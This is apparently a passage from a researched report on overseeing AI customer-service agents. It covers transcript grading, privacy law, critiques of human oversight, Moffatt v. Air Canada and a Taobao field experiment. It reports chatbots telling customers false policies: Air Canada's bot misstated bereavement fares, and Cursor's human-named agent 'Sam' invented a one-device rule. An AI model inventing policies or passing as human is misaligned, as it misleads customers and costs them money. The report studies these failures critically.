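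Repeating the test also matters, because a language model can grade the same transcript differently on different days. Mazza and Levi (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that models acting as judges are costly and unstable on complicated policies, and that their verdicts vary more as the number of clauses grows. Even slight instability would make the retailer's figures unreliable. If the model changed its verdict on 1% of transcripts between two runs, that would affect 1,000 conversations, five times the number of serious failures.

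Mazza and Levi's remedy is to break a written policy into narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions and have small models answer them. Ordinary code does the counting and combines the answers into a verdict. If the agent must transfer a customer after her second request for a person, for example, a small model would decide whether each message contains such a request, and the code would count the requests. A reviewer who doubts a verdict can check the answers behind it to see which one was wrong.

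One of the four tasks in their benchmark has 371 conversations in which the grader must combine evidence from several messages to judge an escalation. Another has 163 full records of agents at work, which are about 28 times as long on average, and little of their text matters. They report that the new method was the most accurate in most combinations of task and model, and that its verdicts hardly changed when it graded the same cases again, whereas large reasoning models changed a substantial share of theirs.

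Stability helps a retailer compare October with September, but it doesn't establish that people would agree with the verdicts, since a grader can make the same mistake every time. In Mazza and Levi's method, people label a small starting set of examples, and a stronger model labels the many examples that the search adds. The finished program therefore partly imitates that model's interpretation of the policy. Mazza and Levi both work for the AI company Plurai and were testing their own method.

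In the two deployments described in most detail, people still set the standard. Nubank tuned its grading model to the majority labels of three analysts. In Wu and colleagues' process, software proposes the cause of each failure, while human reviewers define the correct labels, inspect borderline cases and approve the criteria. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers accepted the software's proposals, which would have directly measured how far a retailer could trust the software.

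Human labels can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues removed 14 of their 506 sets of training examples during cleaning. In some, the help entry labelled correct clearly didn't match the question. In others, the customer had asked about several unrelated things but the label covered only one. A retailer should have two people independently score some of the same transcripts. If they agree on only 85% of hard cases, it makes little sense to demand 95% from the model.

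### The first hundred customers

Transcript review can catch a fault only after it has affected at least one customer. If reviewers read a random one in 100 transcripts, a new fault will affect 100 customers on average by the time it first appears in the sample. This average is the same for common and rare faults, but rare faults take longer to reach it. A fault that gives 3,000 customers a month the wrong delivery date will affect 100 of them in about a day, while one that affects 20 customers a month will take five months.

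The retailer can therefore test whether an action is low-stakes enough for review alone by asking whether it would accept 100 such errors before anybody noticed. It might well accept that many wrong delivery dates. It shouldn't accept even one refund to a stranger's account, or one case of the agent giving advice about a battery that has started to smoke, so these situations need an approval step or a forced transfer. Reading 5% of transcripts instead of 1% would cut the average to 20 customers, but would cost about $8,300 a month, nearly as much as a live supervisor.

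The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault, and some faults are invisible in the transcript. Suppose an agent tells a customer that her parcel will arrive on Thursday, and she thanks it. A reviewer will pass the conversation even if the parcel doesn't arrive. Someone has to check the courier's records later, or notice that the customer wrote again, to discover the error. Bad advice is even harder to detect when there is no later record to check. If the agent explains how to reset a router, the retailer may never learn whether the router works.

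Wu and colleagues' headline figure has a limitation of this kind. Their reviewers compare each answer with the help pages and the firm's policy, so an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated page, such as one quoting the old 14-day limit, would count as correct. Someone must check the pages against the policy now in force, separately from reading chats. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet comprehensively labelled whether the system transferred customers to a person when it should have, so they have so far learned more from the transcripts about its answers than about its handovers.

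### Recording, access and retention

Transcripts also record personal details that customers share with support agents. A customer asking about a late parcel may give her home address, the reason she won't be at home, and the illness that makes the order urgent. She expects the retailer to use these details to find the parcel, but she may not expect an analyst to read them three weeks later or a language model at another company to grade the conversation.

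The retailer can hide names and addresses before anyone reads the transcript, and Wu and colleagues mask customers' messages in the workspace they illustrate. But masking also hides the evidence of some mistakes, such as the agent sending a replacement to the customer's old address. One solution is to mask details by default and let a small group unmask a transcript when the order record suggests a problem.

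Privacy law gives customers rights over these records. Under the GDPR, a customer can ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and the company normally has a month to respond. California's consumer privacy law gives customers similar rights to see and delete their data, and companies have 45 days to respond. A reviewer's notes may also fall under the right of access. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, in *Nowak*, that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a note such as "customer seems to be lying about the parcel" seems similar to those comments. Reviewers should write their notes assuming that the customer may read them.

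In California, the recording itself can lead to a lawsuit. The state's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act forbids recording a confidential conversation, or letting an outsider listen in, without everyone's consent. A customer can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times her actual damages, whichever is greater. If 10,000 of the retailer's monthly conversations were with Californians and a court counted each as one violation, the theoretical total would be $50 million a month.

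Many of these cases depend on whether a company's software vendor is an outsider, because a company doesn't eavesdrop by taking part in its own conversations. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon, Hulu and other companies complained that Google's software had listened to and transcribed their calls. A federal judge declined to dismiss the case in February 2025 because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had. In August 2025 another judge let similar claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant had taken a customer's pizza order for Domino's. Other courts have treated a vendor as an extension of its client when it only stores the conversation for that client.

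A retailer that uses transcripts to correct its own agent faces fairly little legal risk if it has told customers about the recording. A vendor that pools transcripts from all its clients to improve its product looks much more like an outsider, although the pooled data might reveal faults that no single client could find. The retailer can reduce the risk by limiting the vendor's use of the data in their contract and by asking customers for consent before their first message. Scoring stored transcripts the next morning may also be safer than analysing messages live, since the Act's wiretapping section covers messages in transit. But this offers limited protection when the vendor runs the agent, because the vendor then receives each message as the customer sends it.

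There are good arguments both for deleting transcripts early and for keeping them longer. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but it forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A retailer that deletes transcripts after 30 days respects that principle, but it can no longer find customers whom a fault misled months earlier. If a fault takes five months to surface, the retailer needs transcripts going back at least five months to compensate everyone affected.

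New York City's proposed rule would require businesses to keep machine-readable records of the interactions it covers for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that they would have to keep contracts, licences and other documents about the system. The rule was still a proposal in November, when WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) advised companies to comment before the city finalized the text.

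The record of transfers that PYMNTS describes could be small, with a date and a few fields for each chat and none of the customer's messages. But the rule would also make it a deceptive practice to advertise customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" giving customers irrelevant or erroneous information, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). A company accused of that would want the full text to defend itself, and its lawyers may advise keeping everything. With 5,000 conversations a month with New Yorkers, the retailer would then hold 180,000 transcripts at any time, all open to access requests, lawsuits and theft.

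A more careful retailer could keep the transfer log for three years, the full transcripts for perhaps six months, and a description of each fault, stripped of personal details, for as long as the agent is in use. After six months it would lose some evidence it could have used to defend itself, and it would need to keep the transcript for longer if a customer had already complained about the conversation.

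## The view that human oversight can give false assurance

Sceptics think a retailer's supervisors, 15-minute queue and monthly transcript sample can be worse than no oversight if they catch few errors, because managers, customers and regulators relax when they hear that a person is involved. They would rather restrict what the agent can do and make the firm pay for the agent's mistakes.

### Green's argument, step by step

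Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect people from the errors of the algorithms they use.
2. Oversight protects people only if the overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that overseers can't do this.
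4. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt them.
5. When an algorithm harms someone, the agency and its vendor can shift the blame to the frontline employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Green concludes that these policies provide a false sense of security. He also objects to policies that offer human review only on request, because they put the burden on the person the algorithm has harmed.

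Tests like those Langer and colleagues suggest can settle step 3 for a particular group of overseers. Step 4 is much harder to establish because it depends on what an agency would have done if nobody had promised it human oversight.

It is possible, though, to calculate how much extra risk would cancel the benefit of oversight. In an earlier example, the retailer had 200 serious failures a month and its supervisors corrected 42 of them, or 21%. Suppose its managers now feel safe enough to let the agent handle disputed payments as well, and serious failures rise to 260. At the same rate of correction, 205 go uncorrected, which is more than the retailer had before it hired any supervisors. If supervisors correct a share *c* of the failures, customers are worse off once the number of failures has grown by a factor of more than

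1 ÷ (1 − *c*).

If the supervisors correct 21% of failures, a 27% rise in failures is enough to cancel the benefit. If they corrected 80%, failures would have to grow fivefold. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against weak oversight than against oversight that demonstrably works.

His proposal allows for this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence that its employees can catch the errors. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

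### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines the last step of Green's argument in other industries. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

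Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

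Elish's explanation, which is close to Bainbridge's, is that the pilots had to step in at the worst moment with too little practice. Yet under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, so any failure after that can only be the pilot's.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered nothing. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a publicised accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. Her subject is public perceptions of blame, which may influence the law but are separate from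 legal liability. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### Humanwashing

A firm can also get credit for human involvement just by mentioning it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment and leaves out the damage it does. In humanwashing, a developer or commentator uses a phrase such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible, without explaining what the person does or whether that helps.

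They blame the metaphor of the loop, which has two meanings. Someone who operates a robot remotely is part of a control loop, because she receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" about a project only sends them information, and normally expects them to do nothing. If a retailer says it keeps a human in the loop, customers may think that person controls the AI agent when she only receives information about it.

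The law can encourage this vagueness. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gave firms a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop and say no more about it.

They suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and what evidence shows that she has it. An employee who labels old chats so that developers can retrain the agent is part of a learning loop, but she doesn't oversee today's refunds. If the retailer says that supervisors watch its agent, the useful follow-up question is how many of the 200 serious failures they corrected last month.

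Wilson and colleagues go further, arguing that decision systems contain no control loop at all because the outcome does not normally return to the source of the information. This is true of a credit score that a bank sends out once, but it applies less well to a chat, where the customer replies to the agent's answer and a supervisor can correct the next message.

### The employee who inherits the chat

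A customer with a missing parcel is in a very different position from someone whose benefits the government has stopped, or a passenger on a flight over the Atlantic. Green notes that much of his argument also applies outside government, but some parts apply better than others.

Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee Gmail's spam protection "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A support employee with a queue of waiting customers is under much the same time pressure.

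However, when a customer has asked for a person, she has the large advantage of already knowing that something is wrong, so step 3 of Green's argument is weaker for handovers than for supervisors and approvers. She can also put the customer on hold while she checks the order, whereas the pilots could not pause the plane. She deals with customers all day, so she keeps the skills she needs, while a supervisor who only watches the agent is more likely to lose them.

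Elish's account fits best where the employee has no power over company policy. Suppose the AI agent promises a customer $80 for a late parcel, but employees may pay no more than $20. The employee who inherits the chat has to refuse, and the customer gives her a bad rating for a promise she didn't make. Say she handles 500 chats a month and 100 of them come with such a promise. If 90% of the other customers are satisfied and only 20% of these are, her score is

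(400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.2) ÷ 500 = 76%.

Without the promises it would have been 90%. She may lose a bonus, and a manager who compares the scores may decide that the employees need more training. The retailer could avoid this by keeping the promises or by recording the AI agent's errors separately from hers.

Other parts of Green's argument do not carry over as easily. Wilson and colleagues recall that the British government's 2023 white paper on AI described a chatbot as having "little need for human oversight or intervention". If officials already regard chatbots as harmless, a retailer doesn't need to promise oversight to get its agent accepted, which weakens step 4 for the simplest agents. The promise becomes more useful to the retailer once the agent can move money. There is also no democratic body that could approve a retailer's plans. Customers can shop elsewhere, but few will compare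 how retailers supervise their chatbots. Green's requirement that agencies provide evidence is easier to transfer, since a retailer could test its supervisors before launch and publish the results.

### Making the firm pay and limiting the agent

If employees can't reliably correct the agent, the retailer can try to make the agent give fewer wrong answers. Requiring the retailer to compensate customers for those answers gives it a reason to do so. This also puts the cost on the party that can prevent the errors, because the retailer chooses the agent, writes the help pages and sets the permissions, while the employee who takes over a chat controls none of these.

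The retailer can then build its other refund rules into the payment tool, alongside the limit on amounts. Before the tool refunds a return, ordinary code can check that the order belongs to the customer, that the parcel arrived no more than 30 days before her request, and that the total refunded does not exceed what she paid. Employees then don't have to notice refunds that break these rules.

False statements need a different restriction, because a limit on payments doesn't prevent them. The software can add 30 days to the delivery date and insert the resulting return deadline into the agent's reply. If it also blocks replies that contain any other deadline, the agent can't tell a customer that she has 14 days to return an item unless the retailer's policy record is wrong.

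Setting such limits is still human oversight, exercised in advance as Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for a person to correct it, although a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. On this account, the sceptics still rely on a person, but to decide what the agent may do at all instead of judging each action.

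Easy redress covers the errors that remain. An employee paid $25 an hour who spends 24 minutes arguing about a $10 delivery charge costs the retailer another $10, so the retailer might as well refund small sums on request and look for customers who claim too often.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares offered after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which contradicted it because the policy did not cover requests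 made after the trip.

Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim it later. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a return ticket for $845.38, then applied for the reduced fare the next day. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted on 8 February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the refund.

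Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a summary often misattributed to the airline. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. The airline also argued that the correct rule was available on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

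It found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, which here meant that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of 812.02 Canadian dollars. (The two ticket prices add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.)

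Moffatt reached an employee by telephone within hours, but that was not enough to catch the error. The employee might have corrected it with the chat on screen, or by asking what the chatbot had said. A live supervisor would have had to know the policy and read that particular message, which flags for anger or large payments would not have picked out. A payment limit would not have helped, since the chatbot paid nothing.

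Transcript review is a better fit, because a reviewer who compared the chatbot's answer with the airline's page would have seen the contradiction. The review would have had to be quick to help Moffatt, who bought the first ticket on the day of the chat, but a reviewer who read the transcript within five days could still have sent a warning before Moffatt bought the second. Asking the chatbot about every policy page before launch and checking its answers against the pages would have been better still, because it would have protected earlier customers too.

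### Cursor's support bot

Cursor is an AI tool for programmers, made by Anysphere. In April 2025 some users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was an AI agent, and it had invented the policy. Users spread the news on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, and Fortune reported that some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

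The company corrected the error on Reddit three hours after the first post there, according to dev.ua. Michael Truell, one of its founders, wrote that it had "no such policy" and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". In posts that Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes, he said the company used AI as a first filter for support email, now labelled the AI's replies and had refunded the user. The logouts came from a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

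The right to ask for a person is of little use to customers who think they are already talking to one. Cursor's AI agent had a human name, Sam, and its email wasn't labelled as AI, so the user had no reason to ask. The label Cursor added afterwards lets customers know they may want to ask for a person, but it doesn't prevent the agent from giving false answers.

Approval would have been more practical here than in a chat, because people don't expect an instant reply to an email. An employee could have held every message that stated a rule and looked for the rule on the company's help pages. Software could do much of this by refusing to send a policy that has no source page and passing the question to a person. That person might also have noticed that several users had reported logouts just after the company changed how it handled sessions, and told the engineers. Several customers had heard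 the invented policy, according to a New York Times extract in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, so transcript review would probably have found it eventually, but Cursor's users found it first.

Truell named the bot, and Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot. Neither company blamed an employee. This is almost the reverse of Elish's pattern, probably because no employee had been involved in the wrong answers. If a junior employee had approved Sam's email after four seconds, Anysphere could have called it human error. Adding an approval step without giving the approver time to read therefore also gives a firm someone to blame.

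### Where liability and fixed limits fall short

Moffatt's case also shows why most customers won't sue. The decision came almost 15 months after the first refund request. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, answered emails for weeks, and prepared the claim without a lawyer. Few people would do this over a $40 pair of shoes, particularly if they had to pay a $125 fee that is refunded only if they win.

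Suppose each of the retailer's 200 serious failures a month costs a customer $40, or $8,000 in total. If one in 50 of those customers brings a claim and wins, the retailer pays four people $165 each ($40 for the loss and $125 for their fees), or $660 in total. Reading a sample of 1,000 transcripts costs $1,667, so liability on these terms gives the retailer no financial reason even to look for its errors.

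Publicity got Cursor's users a faster remedy, but they were programmers with an audience on the sites where other customers read the news. A regulator can sue on behalf of many people at once, and a retailer can search its logs and compensate everyone who received the same wrong answer. Someone must identify the wrong answer first, so compensating people on this scale requires the transcript review that some sceptics would like to drop.

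Fixed limits have a different weakness. Elish points out that designers cannot plan for every event and that most accidents are edge cases, in which circumstances combine unexpectedly. For example, the software will refuse a return from a customer who was in hospital until the 32nd day after delivery. The rule is working correctly, but most retailers would want to make an exception. If the retailer lets the agent make exceptions, customers will learn what to say to get one. Allowing no exceptions at all means treating some people badly to save small sums. The retailer therefore still needs an employee who can hear the case and is allowed to override the software.

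Weak oversight can also be improved. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island made it a central recommendation to pay more attention to how people and machines work together, including the design of the controls. It did not propose removing the operators. Showing a supervisor the agent's changes to an order is the same kind of improvement, and it costs much less than rebuilding a control room.

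Green's proposal allows for such improvements, since an agency may rely on overseers if it has evidence that they succeed. He differs from supporters of oversight mainly in wanting that evidence before launch, whereas they would often launch the system with a supervisor and improve her tools as problems appear. Under his proposal, the retailer would plant errors in test chats before letting the agent pay refunds by itself. If the supervisors corrected only 21% of the errors, the retailer could keep the agent's refund limit very low until they did better.

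## Does human intervention repair a failed conversation?

A right to reach a person, like live supervision, helps a customer only if that person can still fix the problem. The earlier estimate that access would repair 72 of the retailer's failures a month assumed that employees solve 80% of the problems customers bring them. The best evidence on how much human intervention helps comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, where the company compared workers who supervised an AI agent with workers who answered every customer themselves. Wang and colleagues found that workers who took over could make up for the agent's technical limits but did much worse with customers who were already frustrated, although the evidence about frustrated customers is weaker than it first looks.

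### The experiment on Taobao

In 2024, Taobao had about 38,000 customer-service workers, who were remote gig workers and usually had about three chats open at once. In May of that year, Alibaba built a large-language-model agent and let it handle chats about standardised problems. These "eligible" chats made up less than 10% of the total. In each one, a designated worker supervised the agent and remained responsible for finishing the job. Two programs also monitored every eligible chat, one for signs of frustration and one for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and either could transfer the chat to the worker.

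Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised the agent in eligible chats and answered the ineligible ones themselves, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves. The researchers also had data from the previous two weeks, when nobody used the agent. The dataset, which appears to cover both periods, has 680,676 chats, and customers rated 115,243 of them from one to five.

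With data from before and after the launch, the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (supervisors after − supervisors before) − (other workers after − other workers before).

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two groups of workers and anything that affected both, such as a big sale. The table shows the results, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. Repeat contact means the customer wrote again about the same problem within seven days.

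| Chats | Duration | Repeat contact, percentage points | Rating, points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3% (−5 to −2) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |
| Eligible for the agent | −15% (−21 to −10) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| Ineligible | −2% (−3 to −0.4) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |

In eligible chats, customers got faster service but liked it less. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on repeat contact as limited, but the confidence interval includes a rise of up to five points. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

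Because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, these figures are good estimates of the effect of introducing the agent, warning software and supervisors together. They do not measure how much the supervisors contributed, which would have required a third group of chats in which the agent worked without a supervisor. The experiment compares supervised AI with an all-human service, which is a high standard for human intervention to meet.

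### Technical and emotional escalations

Wang and colleagues illustrate a successful rescue with a chat about a refund. A customer had paid 653 but got back only 598. The agent checked the order and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over in the fourth round of messages, found that the customer's refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the difference. The customer thanked the worker.

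To see how typical this was, the researchers sorted the agent's chats by how a person became involved. In a technical escalation, the software detected that the customer wanted something the agent couldn't do. In an emotional escalation, it detected frustration or doubts about the service. Sometimes the supervisor took over without waiting for the software, and in about a third of the chats nobody took over.

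They then paired each of these 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The pairs matched on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from the matched human-only chats.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact, percentage points | Rating, points out of 5 |
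|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.2) | −0.01 (−0.18 to +0.17) |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 (+1.9 to +10.1) | −0.93 (−1.27 to −0.58) |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 (−6.9 to +0.5) | −0.52 (−0.89 to −0.16) |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.6 (−2.4 to +1.2) | −0.86 (−1.04 to −0.68) |

(The paper's own percentages for duration are different because it reads them directly from a logarithmic scale. Its "64.6 percent" reduction for chats without a takeover is a coefficient of −0.646, and e^−0.646 is 0.52, so those chats were 48% shorter.)

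After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start, and they wrote to support again no more often. The chat took only 20% longer. After an emotional escalation, the chat took 50% longer, the rating was almost a point lower, and more customers had to write again.

None of the four categories consists only of customers who asked for a person. The results are therefore more relevant to live supervision than to a right of access like California's. A customer who asks for an employee at the first sign of trouble may be in a better mood than one whose anger has triggered an alert.

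### Why the emotional escalations look so bad

This comparison is unfair to both the AI agent and the worker who took over, because chats were not assigned to the four categories at random. A chat became an emotional escalation because the customer grew frustrated, while the human-only chat matched with it only had to start in the same way.

Suppose 100 calm customers write to the agent and 100 to a worker, and ten in each group become angry regardless of who serves them. Angry customers give a rating of 2 and calm ones a rating of 4. The software picks out the ten angry customers in the agent's group, whose average rating is 2. The researchers pair them with ten customers from the worker's group who began just as calmly. On average, only one of those ten becomes angry, so their average rating is 3.8. The agent's chats therefore appear to be 1.8 points worse, although neither the agent nor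 the takeover did any harm.

In the real data, customers who later set off the emotional alarm scored 1.73 in their first messages, on a scale where 1 is neutral and 5 is extremely negative. That was about the same as everyone else. Their frustration came later, so the matching could not account for it. Part of the one-point gap in ratings, and of the extra repeat contact, could therefore come from customers who would have become frustrated with anyone.

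Missing ratings may add to the problem, since only 17% of all chats have one. Wang and colleagues show that customers in the two groups were equally likely to leave a rating, but that comparison covers all chats, of which only about 6% were eligible for the agent. Among the pairs for emotional escalations, 23% of chats have a rating, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three categories. If angry customers are more likely to leave ratings, part of the drop in the average comes from a change in who responded.

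Selection bias probably runs the other way for technical escalations, because these customers turned out to want something outside the agent's usual range and so probably had harder problems than the customers they were compared with. Workers still matched the quality of a human-only chat, which makes this the more believable of the paper's findings about takeovers.

### The chats nobody rescued

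Ratings also fell by 0.86 in chats that the agent finished alone. Selection should have favoured the agent here, because this group includes only chats in which nothing prompted a takeover, while the matched human-only chats include some that went badly. The agent's customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so it seems to have solved as many problems as a person would have. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated.

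Multiplying each category's share of chats by its change in rating shows where the overall drop came from:

(0.44 × −0.01) + (0.09 × −0.93) + (0.12 × −0.52) + (0.35 × −0.86) ≈ −0.45.

This is close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. About two thirds of the drop comes from chats that no person entered, and less than a fifth from emotional escalations, so most of it would have remained even if workers had resolved every emotional escalation. A company that wants higher ratings may gain more from changing how its agent writes than from training people to step in.

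Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe an earlier Taobao system in which a human worker handled the conversation. At the start of an after-sales chat, the AI drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution, which the worker could use, change or ignore. In their randomised experiment, chats became faster and ratings rose, while repeat contact within three days did not change significantly. However, the top fifth of workers got lower ratings and more repeat contacts when they had the assistant. Customers may object less to AI that helps a worker than to AI that replaces one, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two systems handled different problems.

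*Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance* (Lin, Lan and Fu, 2025) reports another randomised field experiment, on a large e-commerce platform, which compared two ways for people and AI to share customer service. The names suggest that in reactive oversight a person responds to what the AI does, while in informed reliance the person makes considered use of its help. Informed reliance produced significantly better service, especially in complex conversations and before a sale. This fits the Taobao results, in which people did worst when they stepped in late to fix problems. But language models scored the service quality, so the result does not show that customers were happier or had fewer unsolved problems.

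### Did the workers give up?

Wang and colleagues think the results with frustrated customers were poor because workers saw these chats as hopeless and tried less hard, a pattern psychologists call learned helplessness. To test this, they measured what workers did after taking over and had a language model score the messages. The scores agreed closely with those of two trained assistants on a sample of 500 chats.

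| After the takeover | Supervisor took over unprompted | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 9.9 (9.5–10.3) | 10.0 (9.8–10.2) | 8.9 (8.5–9.4) |
| Seconds to reply | 18.7 (17.8–19.5) | 20.0 (19.6–20.4) | 21.0 (19.9–22.0) |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 57% (54–59) | 58% (56–59) | 44% (41–48) |
| Quality of solution, 1 to 3 | 1.86 (1.83–1.89) | 1.86 (1.85–1.88) | 1.71 (1.67–1.75) |
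| Worker's share of all rounds | 60% (59–62) | 65% (65–66) | 43% (42–45) |

The workers showed about as much empathy with frustrated customers as with others, but they sent them one fewer message, asked fewer useful questions and, most strikingly, were less likely to explain or follow up without being asked. They also took 2.3 seconds longer to reply than supervisors who had stepped in unprompted. They took only about a second longer than in technical escalations, and that difference may be due to chance.

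These figures do not show that workers had given up, and nobody asked them what they were thinking. A frustrated customer may leave early, which reduces the number of messages and gives the worker less chance to follow up. The worker's share of the rounds is also smaller partly because the agent had already handled more than half of them before the alarm went off.

Pay may also have mattered. For ineligible chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay per chat by a quality bonus. For eligible chats, it paid by volume, apparently without the bonus, whether the agent or the worker handled them. A worker who spent ten minutes winning back an angry customer would have earned no more than one who politely closed the chat after three. The same pay applied to technical escalations, so it cannot explain the whole difference, but it would discourage workers most where a rescue takes the most effort. An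 employee on an hourly wage might try harder.

Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* reports that Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for workers who handle frustrated customers. The experiment tested none of these measures. A bonus could help a lot if the problem is that workers have no reason to try, but it will achieve little if customers can no longer be persuaded.

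### When supervisors stepped in earlier

Supervisors who took over without waiting for the software tended to do so early in the chat, before the customer was very annoyed. The software usually detected frustration much later. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps a chat recoverable, so workers continue to try.

The evidence that early supervisor takeovers work better than emotional escalations is stronger for solving the problem than for satisfying the customer. Compared with the human-only chats they were paired with, chats with an early takeover had 3.2 points less repeat contact, while emotional escalations had 6.0 points more. This 9.2-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The gap in ratings is 0.40, with a rough 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.90, so customers may have been equally dissatisfied after both kinds of takeover.

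Timing cannot fully explain the drop either. Ratings fell by half a point after supervisors chose to take over, but not after technical escalations, which also happened early. The supervisors may have noticed customers who were already slightly irritated, or customers may have disliked a sudden change of tone when nothing obvious had gone wrong.

The supervisors also chose which chats to enter, and the data don't show how they chose. A worker who has three chats open and is paid by volume has reason to pick one that looks quick to fix. If supervisors did this, early takeovers went well partly because the chats were easy. If they instead picked chats that were about to fail, early takeover works even better than the results suggest.

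### Better service for everyone else

The arrangement most clearly benefited customers whose chats were ineligible for the agent. Supervisors' ineligible chats were 2% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher than they would otherwise have been. The agent had taken over part of the supervisors' routine work, and they used the time to concentrate. They switched away from an ineligible chat less often and spent six seconds less on other chats while it was open. They also had a financial reason to focus on these chats, since quality affected their pay only in ineligible chats.

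The 0.09-point gain was small, but it applied to 94% of chats and added about 0.086 to the average rating. The larger drop in eligible chats subtracted only 0.024, so customers as a whole were no less satisfied.

The balance depends on how much work the agent does. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the share of eligible chats, *s*, satisfied

*s* × 0.41 > (1 − *s*) × 0.09,

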